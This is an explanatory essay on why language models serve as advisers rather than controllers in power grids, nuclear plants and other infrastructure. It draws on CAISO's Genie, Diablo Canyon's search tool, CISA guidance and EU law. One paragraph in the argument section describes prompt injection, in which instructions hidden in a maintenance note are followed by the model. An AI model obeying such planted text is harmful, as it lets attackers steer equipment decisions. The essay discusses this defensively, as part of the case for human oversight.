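# Why language models advise rather than control in critical infrastructure

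## How infrastructure is controlled, and where a language model can sit

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, fuel and transport. Some of the companies that run these systems now use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots like ChatGPT, to search manuals, summarise reports and recommend actions. People or conventional control systems still open the valves and switch off the power lines. Some people want to keep this division of labour, with the models as advisers. Others doubt that a human reviewer makes the models safe, and a third group would let them act by themselves within fixed limits. Much of the disagreement depends on how such equipment is already controlled.

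### From the valve to the head office

Engineers call the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment operational technology (OT), as distinct from the information technology (IT) of an ordinary office. The basic unit of OT is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its 2023 guide to OT security. A sensor measures something, such as the water level in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with a target (the set point) and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, motor or circuit breaker, carries out the correction, and the loop repeats. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

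OT has long combined automatic control with human oversight. People choose the set points and watch the results on screens, but in many loops automatic controllers make the individual corrections because a person may be unable to make them quickly and regularly enough. NIST gives that as a reason for using automatic controllers, and in the same list of design considerations it calls human oversight "essential" in most safety-critical operations.

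Infrastructure control systems are usually described using the Purdue Model, which sorts machines into levels by how far they are from the physical process. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which uses the model to describe where AI already appears or might appear.

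| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use in the joint guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors and actuators | A source of data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers, which run a single process | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Local supervisory systems, including operators' screens | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator |
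| 3 | Site-wide systems, such as databases of past measurements | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | LLMs and agents that help with workflow; analysis of OT data alongside office data |

Most AI at levels 0 to 3 is predictive machine learning, in which a model trained on measurements forecasts a number or flags an anomaly, for instance that a generator is likely to fail within a month. LLMs are typically used at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data the company has exported from the OT network. This is how the agencies describe common practice. Their separate recommendations include strong advice against letting LLMs make safety decisions.

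A machine's level on this map shows where it is, but what it can do also depends on its credentials. An LLM on the office network could open a breaker if someone gave it the credentials to send commands, while an LLM on a control-room screen could not do so without them.

### Machines that already act alone

When lightning strikes a power line or a tree falls on it, the resulting short circuit (a "fault") can drive enough current through the equipment to destroy it. No operator can react quickly enough to prevent this, so a device called a protective relay measures the current and voltage and signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line when the readings cross a limit. NERC's *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010), from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, distinguishes such protection systems, which automatically disconnect equipment to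 isolate a fault, from control systems, which also work automatically but mostly keep voltages and loadings within set limits.

Primary relays generally operate in one cycle of the alternating current, or about 17 milliseconds at 60 cycles a second, according to *Relays* (2025), a training course from PJM, the company that runs the high-voltage grid across much of the eastern United States. Newer relays are faster. On a 109-mile line in New Mexico, a relay operated in 1.56 milliseconds and the fault was cleared in about 24, according to T&D World's *PNM Line Fault Cleared in 25 Milliseconds with SEL Tech*. The breaker took nearly all of that time to physically open.

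These machines make large decisions too. If demand exceeds generation, the grid's frequency falls, and relays start cutting off customers at preset frequencies. PJM's member companies must have between 25 and 30 percent of their peak load connected to such relays, to be cut in steps of 5 or 10 percent. If the frequency falls to 57.5 hertz, generators typically disconnect automatically after five seconds. Nobody approves these actions as they happen. Chemical plants and other hazardous sites have comparable safety systems, which detect an unsafe condition and bring the process to a safe state. Engineers grade these systems by how rarely they may fail, using a scale called the safety integrity level.

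A relay can fail to trip when it should, or trip when it should not. NERC calls the ability to avoid the first error dependability and the ability to avoid the second security. PJM's course lists wrong settings, damaged control wiring and mice among the causes of these errors. But a relay's rule is short enough that engineers can write it down, test it and work out in advance what the relay should do for a given current. Some machines have acted alone for decades, so the question about language models is which machines may do so, and on what evidence.

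### How a language model produces an answer

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. In the notation of Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, a tutorial for power engineers, the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

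p(w₁, …, w_T) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

Each w is a token, T is the number of tokens, and the bar means "given". Developers first train the model on a vast body of text, adjusting it to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. They then train it on examples of instructions and good responses, and on feedback from people or from automatic checkers that mark answers right or wrong.

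The same prompt can produce different answers because developers usually build some randomness into how the model picks each word. Suppose the text ends with "the operator should" and the model gives "open" a probability of 70 percent and "close" 20 percent. Most runs will continue with "open" and some with "close", and the rest of the answer will follow from that word. An operator can often turn the randomness down, which makes answers more repeatable but doesn't ensure they are correct.

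Rojas and colleagues point out that next-token prediction does not enforce the laws of physics that govern a grid, and that a number the model has made up looks exactly like one from a proper calculation. A reader would have to redo the calculation to tell them apart. In one of their examples, GPT-4o, now an old model, had to add up three electrical loads. It got the total active power (900 watts) and apparent power (913.2 volt-amperes) right, but gave the reactive power as 100 var, when its other two figures imply 154.7. With two worked examples added to the prompt, it got all four values right.

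Such an error is usually called a hallucination, meaning a plausible statement that is false or has no support in the model's sources. Common sense is a looser notion. It is the unstated knowledge of how things and people behave that lets an experienced operator recognize a foolish instruction, or realize that a meter showing zero flow on a busy line has probably broken. A model could get every fact right and still lack common sense, or have plenty of it and still misquote a manual.

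Two additions change what an LLM can do, and the simpler one is retrieval. Before the model answers, a search program finds relevant passages in a set of documents and adds them to the prompt. Rojas and colleagues give the example of a grid connection point whose voltage has been at 1.062 times its nominal value for 90 seconds. The search finds a clause requiring the operator to cut back local generation once the voltage has exceeded 1.05 times nominal for more than 60 seconds, and the model applies and cites it. Retrieval is most useful when the answer depends on a local rule or a recent revision missing from the model's training data.

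The bigger step is to give the model tools, which makes it an agent, meaning software in which an LLM chooses and carries out steps, using each result to decide what to do next. To check whether a grid would survive the loss of a certain line, an agent might fetch the current network layout, run a conventional power-flow program with that line removed, check the resulting voltages and flows, and then run a second program to look for a remedy. Rojas and colleagues separate read tools, which fetch or compute something, from write tools, which change something outside the model, such as a schedule or the position of a switch. An agent that has only read tools cannot change the grid, though it can still give wrong answers about it.

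### One overloaded line, four arrangements

Suppose the 138-kilovolt line between Bryn Mawr and Plymouth Meeting, in the suburbs of Philadelphia, is carrying too much current. An overload is slower than a fault. The line heats up, and the higher the current, the less time there is before damage. PJM therefore gives each piece of equipment a normal rating, at which it can run indefinitely, one or more higher emergency ratings, and a "load dump" rating at the top. Under the default ratings in the manual that PJM (2026) put into effect in May, operators have 15 minutes to bring the flow back down. Above the load dump rating, they have 5 minutes and may have to order the local utility to cut off customers.

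A relay responds in 17 milliseconds, so an LLM that writes out its answer token by token is poorly suited to the relay's job. CISA warns that AI systems may miss the strict timing requirements of OT. An overload allows minutes for a response, which would give an LLM time to be useful, but it would then be competing for the operator's job rather than the relay's.

Opening a breaker elsewhere may be a cheap remedy, because power spreads over every available path and the switching can push some of it off the overloaded line. PJM keeps a list of such switching actions. The one listed for this line is to open a particular breaker at Plymouth Meeting, which may relieve the line by about 15 percent, or 30 megavolt-amperes. According to the entry, the operator should verify the switching and confirm it with PECO, the utility that owns the line. PECO may not be willing if it expects demand in its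 area to peak at 8,000 megawatts or more.

Other entries show why somebody has to study a switching action before using it. In northern Illinois, one action takes about 45 megavolt-amperes off a line and adds about 10 to another. One in Maryland eases the present overload by about a tenth but may make things worse if another piece of equipment fails. PJM (2024) has told state regulators that frequent switching also wears out equipment and carries its own reliability risk. *Towards Smart Corrective Switching* (Balasubramanian, Sahraei-Ardakani and colleagues, 2016) reports that the list grew out of operators' experience, and attributes the limited use of switching to heavy computation and worries about stability. PJM's *Switching Solutions* states that PJM and the line owners keep full discretion over whether to use any of the listed actions.

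A language model acting as an **adviser** reads the alarm, finds the entry in the list, runs a simulation with the breaker open and writes a recommendation. The operator rings PECO, decides, and gives the order through the usual channels. In *eGridGPT*, an early design from a US national laboratory (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), the system would likewise suggest actions and test them on a simulated copy of the grid. A human operator would make the final decision, partly because the software could not be held legally accountable.

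With **human approval of each action**, the agent also prepares the command, with the breaker's name already filled in, and the operator clicks to send it or declines. People call this having a human in the loop. The model still cannot move anything until a person acts, but the operator now checks a command instead of working one out. If the agent has picked the wrong breaker, that check is the last chance to notice.

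Under **human supervision with a power to stop**, the agent sends the command itself while the operator watches. This makes it a controller, because its output changes equipment without a person approving each action. A breaker opens in a few hundredths of a second, so unless the designers build in a delay, the operator can only undo the switching afterwards. That might be good enough for this line, since a new overload elsewhere would usually leave some minutes to close the breaker again. It would be less adequate for an action that trips a power station. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, trouble can escalate before operators become aware of it.

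In the last arrangement, **no human** takes part in the decision. The agent opens the breaker whenever it concludes that it should, and people learn of this afterwards from the log.

PJM's grid already has machines that open breakers without asking a person first. A remedial action scheme is a set of relays and logic that follows a rule such as "if this breaker trips, open those two". In an example from PJM's course, the loss of one line pushes the flow on another past a preset value, and a breaker opens automatically to relieve the overload. People still decide when the scheme is live. PJM checks the computed state of the grid with the line's owner and then tells the owner to enable the scheme, which from then on acts without further approval. This is tolerable because PJM and the owner reviewed the scheme and its effects on the grid before it was installed, and because its rule is short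 enough to review. An LLM in the same role could handle an overload for which nobody had written a rule, and might even take into account that PECO dislikes switching operations on a day of very high demand. But because it would not be limited to written rules, nobody could list beforehand everything it might do.

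## What language models do in grids and power plants today

Utilities use predictive AI to forecast demand and weather, and to find trees growing too close to power lines. LLMs came later, and their first uses have mostly involved documents, such as maintenance requests and nuclear regulations. The harm a wrong answer can do in these uses depends on the model's inputs and outputs, who reviews the outputs, and which systems the model cannot access.

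### California's nightly outage review

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs the high-voltage grid for California and part of Nevada, and oversees grid reliability in much of the western United States. When the owner of a power line or generator wants to take it out of service for maintenance, CAISO's staff have to check that the rest of the grid can cope. They call the shutdown an outage, although customers usually keep their power.

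More than 500 of these requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment arrive every day, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time, according to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Khuhro is a senior vice president at Open Access Technology International (OATI), which built CAISO's AI system, Genie. The article reports on a 2026 conference panel at which Gopakumar Gopinathan of CAISO presented the results.

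Each request has an electronic form, the outage card, which names the equipment, describes the work and records how engineers should represent the outage in their computer model of the grid. Staff return to the card several times over as much as four months. Gopinathan, Thakur and Rahimi (2025), in *Inside CAISO's Journey to Efficiency and Reliability with AI*, a conference presentation, set out the stages:

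| Time before the outage | What CAISO's staff do |
|---|---|
| 90 to 120 days | First review; reject requests with missing information |
| 45 to 75 days | Add or evaluate operating limits and knock-on effects on generators |
| 7 to 14 days | Approve or deny the request |
| 1 to 5 days | Review changes made since approval |
| 1 day | Verify the outages that start the next day |
| Same day | Manage the outage in real time |

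CAISO's market and reliability studies take their information from the requests, so a study can miss a limit that a card leaves out. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO's own description of the project, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan compare the process to airport security, where staff must verify every entry because a single error can have serious consequences.

Genie's main job, which falls in the second-to-last row of the table, is to write a report on the next day's outages. A scheduling program starts it every night. In the design that Gopinathan and colleagues presented, Genie fetches the outages from the database, the relevant operating procedures from a document store, and market data from CAISO's public website. Its report lists the significant outages and any cards with missing or mismatched entries, and staff can read it as a table or a spreadsheet.

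Two of Genie's agents do most of the comparing. One reads the free-text notes that engineers type on the cards. A note might say "nomo applies", where "nomo" is engineers' shorthand for a nomogram, a rule that limits the flow on one part of the grid according to conditions on another. The agent looks the word up in a dictionary of shorthand, corrects any misspelling, and uses an LLM to check whether the rest of the card agrees with the note. If the card has no nomogram attached, the agent flags it.

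The other agent looks for precedents. It converts the card into a list of numbers representing its content, finds the past outages with the closest numbers, and asks an LLM to compare them with the new outage. If earlier outages of the same transformer always forced a nearby generator to shut down and the new card doesn't mention that generator, someone may have forgotten it.

In 2025 Genie ran on Llama 3 and Mistral, which OATI had fine-tuned on its own data. The models run in OATI's data centers, where CAISO's outage data is already stored, so the data doesn't have to leave the network. Llama 3 dates from 2024, so unless OATI has since replaced it, test scores for the leading models of late 2026 are a poor guide to Genie's performance.

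Genie's nightly job reads records and produces a report, but does not open breakers. After interviewing staff, OATI and CAISO listed eight possible uses for Genie. Only one involved Genie creating outage cards itself, and it was the only one they ranked as low priority.

The system has grown since then. Khuhro describes it as live in production, with one agent that answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources, and another that watches critical outages and sends alerts as conditions change. Khuhro calls other agents autonomous because an event such as a new outage can start them without anyone typing a question, but human reviewers keep final authority and see the evidence behind each recommendation.

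CAISO made the same commitment during the pilot, when Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan wrote that operators would retain the final decision and that Genie's suggestions would "remain advisory". CAISO's chief executive still called the project a pilot at the end of 2025 (Mainzer, 2025, *ISO 2025 Year in Review*), so production use presumably began in 2026. The conference slides carried a disclaimer that CAISO's policy is not to endorse any product, including Genie.

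### Eight minutes, forty hours and the missing error rate

Khuhro reports that Genie analyzes more than 500 next-day outage requests in under eight minutes, or less than a second per request, and that reviewing requests takes analysts across several teams around 40 hours in total for each day of outages. The difference between these figures isn't the time Genie saves, because the eight minutes cover only the computer's running time. Analysts still have to read Genie's report, look into what it flagged and make the decisions. Calculating the saving would require the analysts' hours after Genie was introduced, which Khuhro doesn't give.

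The other reported gains are also about speed or convenience. Looking up a procedure or circuit diagram now takes seconds instead of minutes, and staff have a new map of spare generating capacity in each area. These benefits are plausible, and users can easily confirm that a search takes seconds. But none of the figures measures how often Genie is wrong.

Errors are harder to measure than time. If 20 of 500 cards contain a real mistake and Genie flags 30 cards, 15 of them correctly, it has caught three quarters of the mistakes, missed five and raised 15 false alarms. An analyst working through the report will find the false alarms, though checking them takes time. But nobody will know how many mistakes Genie misses unless someone rechecks the cards it passed or adds deliberate mistakes to test it.

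OATI's engineers built artificial test cases, and CAISO's operators tried out each agent separately before OATI combined them, according to Latitude Media's July 2025 article *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. Abhimanyu Thakur, the OATI vice president in charge, explained that they did not want to validate one giant system at the end "because AI systems can hallucinate". But the first measure of success they chose was time, and CAISO was still working out how long a person takes to review one outage. The conference slides from the same month listed the evaluation of accuracy under next steps and included a promise to report on the system's performance. Khuhro's later account includes no results from such an evaluation.

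Someone at the 2026 panel asked how to test for critical events that a model misses. The panelists recommended comparing the model's output with that of conventional methods and validating each use separately. They also recommended keeping people in the loop so that they have a chance to catch signals the model misses.

The strength of that defense depends on how the analysts use the report. The nightly review comes after CAISO has approved the outage and staff have reviewed the card several times. If they keep checking the next day's cards as carefully as before, a mistake Genie misses does no more harm than it would have without Genie. If they gradually come to check only the flagged cards, nobody will catch the mistakes Genie misses. The 40 hours can fall much only if people check less, so saving time partly conflicts with keeping a second line of defense.

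### Searching the paperwork of nuclear plants

Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant, supplies about 8 percent of the state's electricity. It is also the first US nuclear plant to use generative AI, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), bought a system called Neutron Enterprise from the startup Atomic Canyon.

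Neutron helps the people who operate and maintain the plant search the technical reports and regulations they have to follow, which span millions of pages and several decades, according to The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025). Atomic Canyon's founder called Neutron essentially an AI-powered search engine.

The company trained the search models on 53 million pages of public documents from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, using a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, according to Latitude Media's *PG&E deploys nation's first generative AI model for nuclear at Diablo Canyon*. These models are embedding models, which turn each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. Genie's search for past outages relies on the same idea. A worker who types "pump is leaking" might find a report about "loss of seal integrity",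 even though the phrases share no important words.

An embedding model only retrieves existing documents, so it cannot make up a regulation, though it can rank the wrong document first or fail to return the right one. This makes it safer than a chatbot answering from memory, and the worker can check a result by opening the document. Omissions are again the harder error to notice, because someone who finds one relevant procedure has little reason to suspect that a newer version exists. If a designer adds an LLM to summarize the results, it could invent statements, although the worker can still check them against the original text.

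In 2025, Neutron's job was to retrieve documents, and it had no control over the reactor. In a forecast made before the system was installed, executives at Diablo Canyon and Atomic Canyon told Utility Dive that it could dramatically cut the time employees spend searching. They also said it might eventually play a more direct role in building and running nuclear plants. Some of the lawmakers and AI experts in The Markup's story worry about that larger role and want more guardrails in place before the technology spreads.

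In August 2026 Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant. *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the company developed it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which promotes safety at nuclear plants; the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI); and the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association. Commercial plants that belong to these organizations can use it.

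By October, nearly the entire US fleet of 94 reactors had received an offer "to integrate AI into its operations", and most had accepted, according to IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The need that the industry describes is much more modest than having AI run reactors. *What Does Fleetwide AI Actually Mean for the U.S. Nuclear Industry?* (Patel, 2026) starts from the decades of operating experience, research and regulatory guidance that plants have accumulated and need to search, the same kind of problem that Diablo Canyon had. Atomic Canyon tested NIVA in working plants before the launch. The number of reactors that have signed up shows that plant managers expect it to be useful, but is little evidence of how often its answers are right.

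Because many plants share NIVA, a blind spot in it may give engineers at dozens of them the same incomplete answer to the same question. A colleague at another plant who checks with NIVA won't catch the omission. Neutron is Diablo Canyon's own search engine, so its blind spots affect only that plant. But sharing a tool also means that an error one plant reports can be fixed for all of them.

### Prototypes for the control room

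Genie works mainly on tomorrow's grid and Neutron on old documents, so whoever reviews their output usually has time to think. Several research groups want to bring LLMs closer to operators managing the grid in real time.

Vikas Singhvi, EPRI's representative on the 2026 panel, divided the operator's work into making sense of what is happening, deciding what to do, and doing it. In EPRI's plan for a future control room, AI helps with all three, while a person stays in the loop and keeps manual control. Singhvi also separated two uses that people often confuse. In process automation, a language model drafts reports, plans and technical studies. In decision support, AI picks out patterns and suggests actions. Genie does some of each. Its nightly report replaces routine paperwork, while its alerts about critical outages are meant to influence what operators do next.

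EPRI is also exploring whether AI can work safely with live alarms and other operational data. One method is to keep the data separate from the model. For example, a model could write a database query that ordinary software runs, so the model never sees the readings. Another method is to run a downloadable model on the utility's own computers with no outside connection. Both protect mainly against leaks. Khuhro says EPRI's applications also have guardrails designed to prevent hallucination, but gives no figures on how well they work.

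A design from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, leaves the physics to conventional software. Its agent would follow roughly the steps of an experienced operator. Faced with the overloaded line near Philadelphia, it would:

1. check the grid for overloaded equipment and voltages outside their limits;
2. identify the paths along which power is flowing;
3. check the generators' settings and how much more voltage support they can give;
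4. choose a remedy, then run a standard simulation to see whether the grid could still survive the loss of another line or generator.

As in eGridGPT, the LLM decides which calculations to run and explains the results, while a power-flow program does the arithmetic.

Such an agent needs current, well-organized data. If its grid data is ten minutes old, it might recommend opening a breaker that is already open. The laboratory's Alex Anderson warned the panel that stale data can lead to invalid answers and potentially cascading failures. Anderson also wants all of a utility's databases to use one standard vocabulary, the Common Information Model, partly because language models sometimes invent categories of data.

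The operator makes the final decision in these designs, as the analysts do with Genie, but has less time to make it. CAISO's staff get the nightly report before they start their day. An operator dealing with an overload has only a few minutes to check any AI recommendation before the line is at risk.

### New York asks its utilities for a list

On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to describe in writing, within 60 days, every way they use AI. So far this is only the start of an inquiry, though Walton (2026) calls it an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. The order includes the commission's concerns but no findings about any particular utility.

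The commission is concerned that problems such as hallucinations, bias, configuration mistakes, cyberattacks and what it calls "functional brittleness" could affect the safety and reliability of critical infrastructure, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Utilities must also hand over their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks.

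The order defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals people have set. Most of the examples so far would fit that definition without involving an LLM. The New York Power Authority has used AI to analyze drone data on trees and other plants near its lines. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses it for inspections, customer service and early detection of equipment problems. A long inventory would therefore not necessarily include many language models. But utilities have to state whether each system is generative AI or classical machine learning, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

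The first inventories were due in mid-November, and utilities must report twice a year after that. Because the order includes gas and water companies, the reports could show how far language models have spread beyond electricity. Repeated reports could also show when a system first used to search documents has taken on a larger role. They may show less about accuracy, because the order, as Utility Dive and The News International describe it, covers which systems a utility uses and how it governs them. A utility could therefore report in full without counting its systems' errors.

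## The case for keeping language models as advisers

CAISO chose to keep Genie advisory, and Neutron has had no control over Diablo Canyon's reactors. CISA and eight partner agencies recommended a similar arrangement for critical infrastructure generally in their joint guidance of December 3, 2025. They wrote that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments. That statement is narrower than it first appears, and some of the reasons behind it are much stronger than others.

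### What the agencies recommend

In the guidance, "safety" on its own always means functional safety, the part of physical safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. Deciding whether to shut down an overheating boiler is a safety decision, but choosing which pump to service next month usually isn't. The overloaded line outside Philadelphia is harder to classify, because opening a breaker to relieve it is both ordinary grid management and a way to prevent damage. The agencies don't specify where ordinary operation ends and safety begins, so each company must decide for itself.

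The sentence also can't apply to everything the agencies count as AI, because their definition is broad enough to include some conventional safety systems already installed in industrial plants. Those systems make safety decisions all the time, and the agencies don't ask anyone to remove them. The warning is about LLMs and systems that are unreliable in similar ways.

CISA and its partners give two reasons for keeping language models as advisers. AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and it can hallucinate, which would give operators false information to act on. Hallucination is an awkward argument for the advisory role, because an adviser's hallucinations reach the operator too. The agencies say the results could include unsafe operating conditions and equipment damage, so their position depends on operators being able to find the errors. They recommend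 training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading, a second temperature sensor or their own senses.

The agencies are less strict about control in general than about safety decisions. They advise companies to "limit", rather than ban, active control by AI without a human in the loop. For systems in which AI rewrites the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors as points at which a person can step in. An agent that adjusted a pump within a narrow range and stopped for approval at the edge would seem to fit this advice.

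Any process that uses AI should be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation, and the company should decide beforehand how badly the AI must perform to trigger the switch. For example, if an AI system adjusts the flow through a water treatment plant, the plant might return to its old controller whenever the readings leave a set range. Manual operation only works if staff still know how to do it, and CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose those skills. This can also happen when the AI only advises, if operators stop working out the answer for themselves.

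One of the recommendations would enforce the division of labor physically by having the company push data out of the OT network to a separate system, where the AI runs with no lasting connection back in. If the link really runs only one way, an LLM on that system cannot open a breaker, whatever it writes, even if someone has tampered with it. A system in which the operator clicks to approve the agent's command is weaker in this respect because it needs a path from the agent to the breaker, and its safety depends on the software that guards that path.

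The guidance is not binding, so a utility would not break any law by ignoring it, though it might have to justify that decision after an accident. The NSA (2025), one of the nine agencies, described the contents as recommendations when it announced the guidance, and in its summary it asked for a human in the loop in "critical decisions" rather than in all decisions.

### The argument, premise by premise

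The agencies present their concerns as a list of risks and precautions. Put together as an argument, they run roughly as follows:

1. An LLM's errors often look just like its correct answers.
2. A wrong action on physical equipment can do harm that nobody can undo.
3. An attacker can manipulate the model.
4. Nobody can fully explain or audit how the model reached a decision.
5. The model may become less accurate as the plant, the data or the model itself changes.
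6. The model may respond too slowly.
7. People remain responsible for safety.

Therefore, people or conventional control systems should make the decisions on which safety depends, and LLMs should at most inform them.

Plausible errors are the risk most specific to language models. Conventional software has bugs, and engineers sometimes enter the wrong settings in a relay, but the same inputs normally produce the same error, so a test that finds it once will find it again. A language model may get a sum right with one wording of the prompt and wrong with another, and the wrong answer is worded as confidently as the right one.

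Better models would weaken this premise more than any other. Suppose a control room receives 50 recommendations a day, or about 18,000 a year. Reducing the error rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent would cut the number of bad recommendations from about 180 a year to about two.

Whether a mistake is tolerable depends on the damage it would do. Opening the wrong breaker may do little harm if someone closes it again a few minutes later, but a wrong dose of a chemical can't be taken back once people have drunk the water. This danger isn't specific to language models, since relays and human operators can also do irreversible harm. The risk of such harm is a reason to sort actions by their worst outcome, and perhaps to keep LLMs away from only some of them. It can also be a reason to act without waiting for a person, which is why protective relays act alone.

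Language models can also be manipulated. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a maintenance note, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Attackers exploit ordinary software too, but a relay isn't vulnerable to this attack because it doesn't interpret text. A model's accuracy on honest inputs is a poor guide to its behavior when someone is trying to mislead it, so the risk would remain even if models became much more accurate. This risk fairly clearly favors using models as advisers, because a person may still reject a manipulated model's recommendation before it becomes a command.

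Most large neural networks, including many of the predictive models that utilities already use, make decisions that are hard to explain. Large conventional programs are also hard to follow, but an engineer with enough time can usually trace an output to particular lines of code. CISA suggests that operators ask for AI outputs to come with clear documentation of how the system reached its decision. The agency also says it is an open question whether current tools for explaining AI are adequate for OT.

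An LLM can explain an answer when asked, but it generates the explanation the same way it generated the answer, so the explanation can also be plausible and wrong. A quoted clause from a manual or the result of a power-flow program is more useful because the operator can check it without trusting the model.

A more accurate model isn't necessarily easier to inspect. Utilities can't inspect an operator's brain either, but they trust operators because of their training, exams and record on the job. If a model built up a comparable record, its opacity would matter less for everyday use. It would still matter after an accident, when investigators want to know what went wrong, and in industries where regulators require an audit trail.

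The agencies use "drift" mainly for what happens when a model receives data unlike its training data, for instance after a plant changes its process. Conventional equipment has a similar problem. If a utility builds a new power station near a line, the old relay settings may no longer be right, and engineers have to recalculate them. An LLM can also change because the vendor hosting it replaces it with a new version, and tests of the old version may not apply to the new one. OATI avoids this by running Genie's models itself.

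The remedy for drift is to keep the model version fixed, monitor the results and retest after every change. An adviser needs these measures as much as a controller does, so drift alone is a weak reason to prefer one to the other. The main advantage of an adviser is that somebody might notice the advice getting worse before it affects the equipment.

LLMs are too slow to do a relay's job but not too slow to help with an overload, and a person is often slower. When time is very short, latency is therefore a reason to prefer conventional automation to both, so it is strange that CISA gives it as one of its reasons for keeping a human in the loop. CISA may mean that a late command can arrive after conditions have changed, and that a person might notice and withhold it. Making models more accurate doesn't make them faster and may make them slower, since they often get better answers by writing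 out longer reasoning first.

The last premise would hold even if the model were perfect, because it concerns law and morality, not performance. But it doesn't follow that a person has to approve each action. People meet their responsibility for protective relays by choosing the settings and by testing and maintaining the device. CISA and its partners similarly describe AI as one more tool that people make and answer for. But people can't responsibly hand a decision to a machine when nobody has good grounds for expecting it to decide well.

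If the model were much more accurate, the case for keeping it as an adviser would depend less on how often it is wrong and more on whether anyone can tell in advance when it will be wrong. The agencies call it vital for operators to understand the conditions in which an AI system fails. They also want operators to compare its false alarms with the number of real events, which can make a good model look much worse. Suppose a model screens 10,000 alarms a month, of which ten signal real danger. It catches all ten but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, or about 100, so only one warning in eleven is real. After checking ten false warnings in a row, an operator may check the next one less carefully.

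Advisory use is one way to collect such figures. A utility can record what the model recommended, what the operator did and what happened, without letting the model's errors reach the equipment unreviewed. This fits CISA's recommended testing sequence, which starts on dedicated test equipment, moves to realistic systems outside production and only then goes into production. Collecting this evidence is perhaps the most persuasive reason to keep models as advisers, because it applies even if the models are good.

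However, this argument supports keeping the model as an adviser only for a time. If the model's record turned out to be good, the same argument would favor giving it more control, and the agencies don't say how well it would have to perform first. Even a long record might include few of the rare emergencies in which a mistake would do the most damage.

### European law draws a different line

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI meant as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, part of the Act's preamble, explains that a failure could endanger life and health on a large scale and disrupt ordinary life.

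The duties for such systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. The amendment took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the infrastructure systems and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. A European utility can therefore run an AI safety component in December 2026 without yet having to meet the high-risk rules.

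One reason the EU gave for the delay is that technical standards were late. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The bodies writing these standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research reports that by October 2026 they had finished one, on quality management for organizations that supply AI systems.

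According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use before December 2, 2027 stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Utilities may want to replace the model underlying an LLM system every year or two, and the system could lose its exemption if that counts as a significant change.

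The amended law also narrows the meaning of "safety component". According to the preamble to the European Union's amending regulation, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems meant solely for user assistance, performance optimization, efficiency or automation don't count. The classification depends on the purpose the provider gives the system, not on whether the system advises or controls. "User assistance" describes most advisers, but "automation" could describe a controller.

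The table shows some of the worked examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), with the classifications that the Commission and McCann FitzGerald give.

| System | What it does with its output | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic monitoring that adjusts traffic lights | Acts | Yes |
| Detection of heavy objects on weak bridges | Informs | Yes |
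| Detection of anomalies in grid data, to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Informs | Yes |
| Warnings to a grid control center about an impending outage | Informs | No |
| Forecasts of electricity demand, with safety functions handled separately | Informs | No |
| Prediction of maintenance needs on a gas pipeline with independent safety systems | Informs | No |

Several of these systems only inform people, and the draft classifies some as high-risk and others not. The outage warning is not high-risk, partly because it "only enriches the decision-making options" of the operator, who can then switch loads to prevent the outage. Anomaly detection also supports decisions, but it is high-risk when it monitors critical grid functions. In another example, a human operator checks anomalies in grid data, and the Commission considers that system to have no direct safety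 function. The difference seems to be how closely safety depends on the output, but an engineer could reasonably classify these systems differently.

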